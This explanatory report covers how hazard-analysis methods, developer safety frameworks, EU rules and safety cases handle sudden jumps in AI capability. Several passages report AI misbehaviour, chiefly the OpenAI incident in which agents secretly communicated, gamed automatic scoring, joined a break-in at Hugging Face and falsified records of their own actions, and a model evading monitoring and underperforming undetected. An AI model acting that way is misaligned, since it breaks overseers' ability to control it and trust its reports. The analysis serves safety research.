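Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or the theft of a model, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard must be a state of the system that its operators can control and always want to avoid. The operators of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material but not which way the wind blows, so only the release is a hazard. "Aircraft in flight" isn't a hazard either, because operators want aircraft to fly.

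By the same reasoning, "the model is very capable" isn't a hazard, since the developer wants a capable model. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) offer a better candidate, which is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. This hazard covers hacking, biology and capabilities that nobody has thought of yet.

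Analysts then turn the hazard around to get constraints, which are rules that the system must obey. Carlucci and colleagues derive two main ones:

1. The safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.
2. If they fall short, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.

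The second constraint is especially useful for sudden capabilities because it tells the developer what to do when the first has already failed.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and how they learn about the results. The developer is the controller, and the model, both in training and in use, is the process it controls. The developer can continue training, release the model or apply stronger safeguards, and it gets feedback from periodic evaluations. Its process model is its judgement about whether the AI model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which company policy requires stronger safeguards. Suppose the developer wrongly believes that the model is below the threshold.

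In the third step, analysts go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The developer does not apply strong safeguards to a model above the threshold | Apply strong safeguards to every model above the threshold, even if only staff use it |
| Somebody gives it | The developer releases a model above the threshold with ordinary safeguards | Never release a model above the threshold with ordinary safeguards |
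| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The developer applies strong safeguards to a model above the threshold only after staff have begun using it | Have strong safeguards in place before anyone uses such a model |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The developer continues training after the model has crossed the threshold, although strong safeguards are not ready | Stop training at the threshold until strong safeguards are ready |

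All four examples describe the model's true state. Leveson and Thomas warn against writing "when the developer wrongly believes that the model is below the threshold", because a false belief is only one possible cause of an unsafe command. A developer might also know that its model is above the threshold and release it anyway to keep up with a competitor, and the constraint forbids release in either case.

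The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe commands could arise. Leveson and Thomas describe four ways a controller can end up with a false process model, and all four can happen in AI evaluation. The feedback can be wrong, for example because the evaluators elicited the AI's abilities badly. It can be right but misread, as when someone treats a 1% success rate as zero. It can arrive too late, after the developer has replaced the version the evaluators tested. Or it may not exist, because nobody has written a test for the ability.

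An analyst can leave a capability out of a fault tree without noticing. An unlisted capability can still enter an STPA analysis, because the procedure requires the analyst to ask what the developer could be wrong about without any test to correct it. The answer will be a gap in the tests rather than the name of a capability, but the developer can still act on it, for instance by limiting the model's network access or hiring outsiders to look for abilities that the tests don't cover.

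Analysts also look for cases where the command is right but has no effect. For example, a developer may decide to withdraw a model after publishing its parameters, but other people will already have copies.

The control loop also shows why sudden gains are harder to handle than gradual ones. Suppose a developer evaluates a model every three months during training, takes two weeks to analyse the results and needs another two months to strengthen the safeguards. If a sudden gain takes the model past the threshold just after an evaluation, it will lack adequate safeguards for about five and a half months. Evaluating twice as often would reduce this to four months, and preparing the safeguards in advance instead would reduce it to three and a half. If the gain were gradual, earlier evaluations would show the model approaching the threshold, and the developer could start work sooner.

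### The day the model changes

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose staff use AI agents to write code. They reconstructed the company from public documents. They considered fault trees but decided against them for two reasons. Fault trees trace accidents to the failure of individual parts, so they can miss dangerous interactions. Fault trees also assume a clear triggering event, which may not exist if people lose control of AI gradually. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) covers a wide range of scenarios, from an AI that quickly copies itself out of its developer's reach to a slow loss of human influence.

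The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a fault tree manual also describes a failure in which everyone did his job. In its example, General Beauregard's three messages arrived in the wrong order although no rider failed at his task. The second is a good reason to avoid fault trees for gradual loss of control, but not for a capability that appears between one model and the next, because the arrival of a new model is a clear trigger.

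Carlucci and colleagues also decided against estimating probabilities, which SaferAI does for cyberattacks. No catastrophic loss of control has happened, there is no established way to break one down into steps, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are still immature.

Their STPA has three controllers (a safety team, a software engineer and the AI agent itself), which can take seven kinds of action between them. From these the researchers derived 22 unsafe control actions. In one, the agent runs computer commands that go beyond its assigned task. This would cover an agent that breaks into a network while working for an honest customer, the event missing from the fault tree for cyberattacks. The analysts could identify this action without foreseeing that a model would become good at hacking, because they only had to know that it could run commands.

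The seven actions don't include the decision to introduce a new model, but the other two methods cover it. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a plan for missing responsibilities before anyone builds the system. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to AI companies' published safety policies and the relevant laws. The documents name somebody who can expand a model's use, by allowing temporary internal deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to cut it back. The researchers acknowledge that the companies may have such a person without saying so. If they don't, a developer could detect a mismatch between a model and its safeguards and still be slow to respond, because it would be nobody's job to restrict the model.

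The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to find dangers that build up from ordinary variation in people's work, even when every control operates as designed. Carlucci and colleagues used it to identify a pattern they call "model swap discontinuity", in which a company upgrades its model and the agent's behaviour changes, but the company's oversight is still adjusted to the previous model. Standards of oversight can also slip over weeks or months, but an upgrade creates the gap at once. The researchers expect this when staff get a new model before the company has fully tested it. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Mythos Preview, which staff began using widely after a 24-hour review, before the most worrying behaviour had appeared.

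The FRAM analysis also shows that one set of company policies shapes how engineers, agents, code reviewers and monitors all work. If the company bases those policies on a false belief about the model, it weakens several safeguards together. Suppose that three safeguards each fail 5% of the time if the evaluation was right and 50% of the time if it was wrong, and that one evaluation in ten is wrong. The chance that all three fail is

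0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.013

or about one in 80. An analyst who assumed that the safeguards were independent would multiply their average failure rates and get 0.095³, or about one in 1,200. STPA and FRAM are good ways to find a shared cause like this. To work out how much it matters, an analyst still needs the arithmetic of a fault tree.

### Does the method fit AI?

Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft, where people largely agree on what counts as an accident. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three kinds of AI system: a linear regression that would warn Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning program that would set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to make storyboards. They found that STPA's four steps work for AI if analysts adapt them, because AI's inner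 workings can be opaque, its capabilities uncertain and its outputs complex.

How much STPA needs to be adapted depends on the system. The sepsis program has one task, and a doctor makes the final decision. An image generator can produce almost anything a user describes, and people disagree about which results are harmful. Rismani and colleagues therefore count any violation of something stakeholders value as a loss, not just injury or damage.

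They turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). In their view, the method helps analysts find hazards that build up from separate small problems, consider social causes of harm, trace each harm to somebody who could reduce it, and keep looking for new hazards. The evidence is mainly their own experience with the three analyses. None of the systems they analyzed was an agent that could plan and act in many fields, which is the kind of system most likely to surprise its developer.

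*RL-STPA* (2026) points out that the steps of STPA correspond clearly to engineered components in a traditional system, but analysts have to reinterpret them for a neural network. For an agent that can run programs, for example, the diagram shows one command with a huge number of possible uses. If the analyst keeps this as a single broad entry, it will cover abilities that nobody has foreseen but give engineers little guidance. Breaking it down into specific uses gives better guidance but will miss some uses.

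### An arrow missing from the diagram

Leveson and Thomas describe their four kinds of unsafe control action as provably complete, but this is true only of the commands the analyst has drawn. STPA misses a connection left out of the control structure, just as fault tree analysis misses an event left out of the tree.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how much a missing connection can matter. The company was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scoring. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging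 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the others could learn from. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Testing the agents one at a time would have revealed none of this, however good the tests were.

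In STPA terms, OpenAI's process model was that the agents were isolated. But the agents shared an internal service that was not designed to keep its users apart, so no component had to fail, just as none had to fail on the Mars lander. An analyst who drew the evaluation as OpenAI intended it would have put no arrows between the agents. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider what else could influence each process, so a careful analyst might have found the connection, though this is easier to say after the incident.

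Leveson and Thomas also recommend writing down the assumptions behind a safety analysis and checking them for as long as the system operates. The designers of TCAS, for example, assumed that traffic might reach 24 aircraft within five nautical miles by 1990 and would not exceed that for the next 20 years. When two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, several assumptions about air traffic control were no longer true. Two controllers should have been on duty, but the control centre had been leaving one alone at night for some time.

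"The agents cannot communicate" is an assumption of this kind. A developer can check it without the much harder task of predicting what the agents would do if they could communicate. Many safeguards against unexpected capabilities can be checked in the same way. For example, testing whether a model can reach the internet is easier than listing everything it might do there.

### Judgement without probabilities

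Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. Their own results show how much depends on judgement. They link 18 of their 22 unsafe control actions to the hazard of mismatched safeguards, including shutting down a model that is working normally, which has no obvious connection to that hazard. They used one language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another to group them, and they warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. No one has confirmed their findings with a company's internal data.

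STPA also doesn't rank its results by likelihood. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they could lead to, but that doesn't help much here because Carlucci and colleagues connect mismatched safeguards to all six losses on their list, from stolen secrets to a damaged reputation. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because estimates made without operating data would look more precise than they are.

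Touzet and colleagues count STPA as a useful tool for AI. In their example, an automated filter approves a disguised request for dangerous biological instructions, and the human override comes too late. But they argue that scenarios without estimates can't support decisions about trade-offs. For example, a developer that has identified 22 unsafe control actions but can afford to prevent only five needs some way to choose which five.

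One compromise is to rate the safeguards instead of the threats. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, uses the effectiveness of the measures against a hazard as a stand-in for the hazard's probability. This is similar to switching on a capability in a fault tree, but any rating of how well a filter works against an untested ability is largely a guess.

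Deliberate resistance is a problem for FRAM in particular, because the method assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent trying to evade oversight would violate this assumption. The agents in the OpenAI incident did so when they looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. STPA can allow for an adversary, because analysts can ask at each point in the loop whether somebody could tamper with the feedback. But here the adversary is the process the developer is trying to control. A more capable model may be better at tampering, so the feedback could become less reliable as the developer's need for it grows.

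Even with honest feedback, the developer has to detect the capability. Carlucci and colleagues' second constraint requires the developer to notice when a model has outgrown its safeguards, but gives no method for doing so. STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case a model has an ability that every test has missed. A developer that took this literally could never release a model, because no set of tests can rule out every ability. It therefore has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and STPA provides no rule for that decision.

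## How do developers' safety frameworks allow for sudden jumps?

Safety frameworks allow for a sudden jump mainly by leaving a gap between the last model that tested as safe and the level of ability that would be dangerous. In 2023 and 2024, the leading companies measured this gap in training compute and published numbers for it. They have since dropped those numbers and now rely more on early-warning tests, recurring reports and their own judgement. They sometimes apply strong safeguards to a model before they know whether it needs them.

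### Threshold, test, safeguard

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes the design most of them share. The developer names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models to see how close they are. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or stop. Nine of the 12 frameworks contain capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development.

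The design works if the developer tests the model when it is close to the threshold but still below it. When an ability improves gradually, the developer has plenty of time to do this. When it jumps between two tests, the model is safely below the threshold at the first test and above it at the second, perhaps after staff have used it for weeks. This can happen even if the developer has chosen the right threshold and the tests are perfectly accurate.

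### Testing at multiples of compute

The early frameworks tied tests to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A new algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles effective compute. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set the shortest interval between tests. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed for the longest, and Anthropic's was in between.

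| Company and year | Growth in effective compute before the next test | Other trigger | Tests during a 100-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | A major algorithmic breakthrough | 6 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | Three months | 3 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | Three months of fine-tuning | 2 |

None of these intervals is still in force. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company extended its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, because frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The February 2026 rewrite has no compute multiple. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework ties testing to new models and significant updates. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company makes a full assessment before a new model's first external release, and repeats it if a later version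 is so much better that the original case for accepting the risk may no longer hold.

A compute multiple was always an imperfect trigger, and reinforcement learning has made it less reliable. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Effective compute is supposed to include such gains, but there is no agreed way to convert a better training method into an equivalent amount of compute.

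### Would a sixfold buffer have been enough?

Anthropic's 2023 policy also required a buffer, so a model could count as safe only if it would probably still be below the threshold with six times the effective compute. The next test was due at four times the compute, which left a 1.5-fold margin for error.

Whether such a buffer is wide enough depends on how steeply the ability rises with effective compute. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds at half of a set of attack tasks, and the developer sounds an alarm at 10%. The odds of success are then 1 to 9 at the alarm and 1 to 1 at the danger point. If the odds grow in proportion to effective compute, reaching the danger point takes nine times as much effective compute as reaching the alarm, which is more than the buffer requires. A model just under the alarm at one test will succeed 31% of the time at the next, which sets off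 the alarm while effective compute can still more than double before the model is dangerous.

If the odds of success instead grow with the cube of effective compute, the alarm and danger points are only 2.1-fold apart. A model just under the alarm point at one test then succeeds 88% of the time at the next, so the developer never tests it between the two points. With OpenAI's twofold interval, the success rate at the next test would be 47%, just below the danger point.

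The developer could restore the sixfold buffer by setting the alarm to trigger earlier, at success odds of 1 to 216, or about 0.5%. At that rate, a 200-task test would record no successes 40% of the time. The developer would also have to know in advance how steep the curve is, which is hard to estimate from low scores.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty within a year. On its policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not predict buffers with confidence, so it used rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold figure and asked for informal estimates of the effect of further scaling.

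Forecasting has improved since 2024. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for example, used hints to predict a mathematics score to within 3 points across a 1,000-fold increase in compute. This makes a numerical buffer more realistic, at least for abilities that have a test with worked solutions, but none of the three companies has reinstated one.

### Early warnings and better elicitation

Google still has a buffer but has not published a number for its size. Its "early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, Google's name for a threshold. Google sets an alert threshold below that level, which is meant to show when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or lower the alert threshold.

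If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, its response can include moving the alert closer to that level. This is sensible if the alert was badly placed, but outsiders can't check whether it was, because Google's framework does not say how wide the buffer between the alert and the critical level should be.

In April 2026, Google added a second set of warning thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for abilities that pose significant but less severe risks. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research, and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). They do not cover cyberattacks, the field in which Claude Mythos Preview made its jump.

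A buffer also has to cover improvements that other people make with better prompts or tools after the test. Anthropic's first policy dealt with this by having evaluators use 1% of the training compute for elicitation. Since 2024 the company has preferred the looser standard of matching the effort it expects from attackers. Google tries to test a model with the tools and inference compute that people are likely to use with it. METR found commitments to full elicitation in seven of the 12 policies.

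These commitments are easier to write than to carry out. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Evaluators now also have to consider whether a model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could do this without being detected. More prompts and tools would not necessarily correct the resulting scores.

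### When nobody can rule the threshold out

A developer that isn't sure whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices with weapons. This removes the need for a precise buffer. It also means the tests have to show that a model is below the threshold, since an unclear result leads to more protection.

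OpenAI made the most demanding use of this approach so far with Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

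On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of testing, it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical. It released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work.

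OpenAI therefore took the precaution more than three weeks before it was sure, but after Astra already had the ability. Some work with Astra must have been running under weaker security, since there was work to pause. Astra also scored 100% on one of the tests, so that test could no longer show how far the model had advanced. OpenAI suspected that the test's contents had leaked into the training data and built a new test from 20 more recent flaws.

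The July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved other OpenAI models, shows what can happen without the precaution. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said nobody was monitoring the model responsible because the company had underestimated it. If a developer chooses safeguards to match its estimate of a model, underestimating how dangerous the model is will weaken them.

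OpenAI has since made monitoring less dependent on such estimates. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. A company that expected its rivals to carry on might be reluctant to accept the extra compute and delays for a model that could turn out to be harmless.

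Precaution also becomes less informative as models improve, because once a developer can never rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold no longer helps it decide which models need extra care. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already decided to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

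### What the companies dropped and added

Anthropic made the largest change. In its earlier policy, it committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace.

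Anthropic now promises to delay development only in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors. It says it would also strongly consider a pause in other cases. Its safety policy no longer lists the exact safeguards for future levels of ability, and calls for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

In return, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, that estimates the risk remaining after safeguards. A jump could easily fall between two reports, since Mythos Preview appeared about two months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic must therefore publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days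 of recognising this. The deadline does not stop staff from using the model before the analysis is published.

Version 3.4, in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, so the policy did not require Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

The threshold for automated research is unusual because the speed of progress can trigger it. Anthropic will consider it crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major cause. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean 81-fold growth in the same period. New abilities that nobody has named can trigger this threshold, but only if they affect the overall pace of progress. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility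 that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its case on misalignment.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite by the person who led it, says some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. GovAI thinks it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. When capabilities jump suddenly, flexibility is useful if the company reacts quickly but dangerous if it explains the jump away. A fixed rule would have been easier for outsiders to enforce.

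The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reduced its levels to two thresholds, High and Critical, and removed persuasion. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also introduced research categories for possible dangers that do not yet have thresholds, including sandbagging and a model's ability to copy itself. These categories cover abilities that the company has thought of but can't yet measure. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* was describing protection in stages, starting with isolated environments during research. Isolation helps with a sudden jump in capability because it is in place before anyone has tested the model.

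Google's April update added the tracked levels and raised the recommended security for some abilities. Rijo (2026) counts three types of ability in *Google raises security to level 2+*. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the update an improvement but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement. Google can also accept a risk partly because other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. That reasoning would not apply to the only company to make a jump. In September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

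### What the EU asks for

Companies can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code deals with later improvements more explicitly than the companies' own frameworks do. Signatories must model each serious risk they identify, using state-of-the-art methods and written scenarios. They must also define risk levels by what models can do. METR quotes the requirement that at least one level be higher than the model has reached, which keeps companies from running out of thresholds the way evaluators have run out of hard tests.

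Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. Companies can use these forecasts to plan their safeguards. If a company estimates a 30% chance of reaching the next level within six months, and the safeguards take nine months to build, it should start building them before any test gives a warning.

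Finally, the Code requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment, poor elicitation and the possibility that safeguards fail. Anthropic's sixfold buffer and elicitation rules were meant to solve the same problems. The Code lets each company choose the size of its margin, so two companies could choose very different margins and both argue that they comply.

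The Code also requires lighter tests at chosen points during a model's life, and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. Open-ended testing is the only one of these requirements aimed at abilities that nobody has listed. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match the Code and California's law.

### Waiting before using a new model

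In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, along with several voluntary steps (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

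The 14-day wait does not depend on a test result, so it applies even if a model has an ability that nobody thought to look for. But it can reveal a problem only if someone tests the model during that time, and how much it helps depends on how quickly testing would find the problem. Suppose testing takes 30 days on average to reveal a certain dangerous behaviour, with the same chance each day. Fourteen days of testing would then reveal it 37% of the time, compared with 3% for a 24-hour review like the one Anthropic held for Mythos Preview.

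The six-week delay may postpone dangerous abilities by much less than six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December a median postponement of two to three days. The delay's main value would have to come from what Anthropic does with the time.

### Should the limit be on risk?

These methods are all meant to detect a level of ability, but a company could instead set a limit on risk. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider such limits more principled than limits on ability, because society cares about ability only insofar as it leads to harm.

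A developer can also use a risk limit to work out how strong its safeguards need to be after a jump. In the cyberattack tree with three basic events, the total risk was 0.0006, or 0.06 if the model was certain to be capable. If the limit were 0.001, the developer would be within it today, but a capable model would put the risk at 60 times the limit. To stay within the limit whatever the model can do, the developer would have to bring the combined chance of filter failure and theft down to 0.001. A capability threshold would determine when the developer should strengthen its safeguards, but not by how much.

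The reply is that nobody knows these probabilities well enough. In the same tree, uncertainty about the filter alone meant the total could be anywhere from 0.00015 to about 0.005. The limit falls inside that range, so an honest analyst could not say whether the developer is meeting it. A company that wanted to release its model could choose an estimate below the limit.

Koessler and her colleagues largely accept this objection. They recommend that companies use risk limits to decide where to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. They would give risk limits a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable, and they think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limits. This compromise is reasonable when capabilities improve gradually, but companies would have to change the capability thresholds whenever a jump altered the risk model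 behind them. Anthropic has moved partway towards judging risk directly. Its policy requires the company to state in its Risk Reports how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it, but sets no numerical maximum.

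## How can a safety case argue that a capability is absent?

A developer can make a good case that one version of a model, with particular tools and a fixed amount of computation, fails at a particular set of dangerous tasks. That conclusion is harder to extend to everything people will do with the model, and no test result extends it to the next model. Researchers call it an inability argument when a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing, even if nothing stops it from trying. In 2024, AISI considered such arguments sufficient for severe risks such as an irreversible loss of control over AI, because models then lacked the necessary abilities. By 2026, the strongest models had become too capable for many of the tests, and developers were relying on other arguments.

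### The parts of a safety case

AISI lists three things a safety case needs: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also includes the scope, which is the system and setting the claim covers. Suppose the claim is that a model can't help an amateur break into a power company's network. The evidence might be that it failed 100 hacking exercises. The argument would have to show why a model that fails the exercises would also fail in a real attack, and the scope would specify the model's version, its tools and who can use it.

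A defeater is a possibility that would undermine the argument if true, for instance that the model could do the exercises with better prompts. The developer has to answer each defeater or say openly that it accepts the remaining risk.

Inability arguments depend heavily on two kinds of step, decomposition and substitution. In decomposition, the developer splits a broad claim into narrower ones, such as one for each type of attack, and assumes that together they cover the broad claim. In substitution, the developer replaces a claim about the real world with a claim about a test, and assumes that the test is representative. A new capability can make either assumption false even if every test result in the safety case is still correct.

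### An inability argument for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out such an argument for a hypothetical model in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They start from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and break this down until they reach claims that evaluators can test. They set no numerical limit on the risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably.

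The first two columns below condense their template. The third shows whether a scale-up, a new tool or better elicitation would most directly overturn each claim.

| Claim | Support | Overturned by |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks | True by definition | None |
| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case, an emergency plan for taking the model offline | Scale-up, new tool |
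| The developer has found the easiest attack scenarios | Published research, experts, outside review | Scale-up, new tool |
| The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | The five claims below | All three |
| The test tasks and pass marks reflect real attacks | Experiments with people, expert opinion | Scale-up, new tool |
| The test set-ups match how attackers would use the model | Expert opinion | New tool |
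| The model scored below the pass mark | Test results, independent review | All three |
| The evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Records of their methods, comparison with the best known techniques | New tool, better elicitation |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | Further training on correct solutions | Scale-up |

An apprentice here has one to three years of professional experience and is at the third of seven levels, which run from complete novices to well-resourced states. The developer tests the easiest scenarios first because a model that can't help with simple attacks probably can't help with harder ones. This reasoning works if attacks that are hard for people are also hard for models. Claude Mythos Preview is a reason not to rely on that assumption, because its skill at exploiting flaws jumped while its skill at finding them may not have.

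Every attack is either conventional or novel, but the list of scenarios under that split may not be complete. Goemans and colleagues define each scenario by a human attacker, a method and a target, so their list, like SaferAI's risk models, leaves out an AI agent that breaks into a network unprompted. In 2024 they called such abilities speculative and left autonomous attacks to later research.

The developer promises to watch for novel attacks and respond to them. Goemans and colleagues themselves give two reasons to doubt this argument: the harm could come faster than the response, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

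The last row of the table depends most directly on the dispute about sudden capabilities. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could not hide an ability from further training on correct solutions without "a sudden and significant jump in capabilities". To rule out such a jump, they would look at the trend in test scores or pretraining loss across a family of models. Pretraining loss would be a poor guide because it barely changed between GPT-4o and the much more capable o3.

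### A hundred failures in a row

Even if every assumption in the template holds, the test results support a weaker claim than "the model can't do it". Suppose a model fails all 100 independent trials of a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than about 3% of the time. A rate just below 3% would still mean almost 30,000 successes in a million uses. A handy approximation for n trials without a success is an upper limit of 3/n:

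| Trials without a success | Upper limit on success rate | Successes this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The trials also have to be independent. If the evaluator ran ten different tasks ten times each, and the model either always or never succeeds at a given task, the hundred runs count as only ten independent trials. The upper limit on the share of tasks the model can do is then 26%.

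None of this applies to the next model, on which the evaluator has run no trials. Pooling results from earlier models doesn't help much. If five of them each failed all 100 trials, the limit would fall to 0.6%, but this assumes that the five models and their successor have the same success rate, which is false for an emergent capability.

### Forecasting rare answers

Counting successes discards information, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. A model may refuse two dangerous questions even though the chance of a harmful answer was one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to forecast how a model will behave when it receives far more questions than evaluators can ask.

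They concentrate on the riskiest questions. Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful answer that only one question in n reaches or exceeds. When n is large, they find that approximately

ln(1/Q(n)) = k · n^(−c)

where k and c are positive constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest questions in the test. Every tenfold increase in the number of questions therefore shrinks ln(1/Q) by the same factor. If it halves each time, the results could look like this:

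| Number of questions | ln(1/Q) | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

An evaluator who asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But the same evaluator could use the probabilities to forecast about a one-in-seven chance of at least one harmful answer across 100,000 questions.

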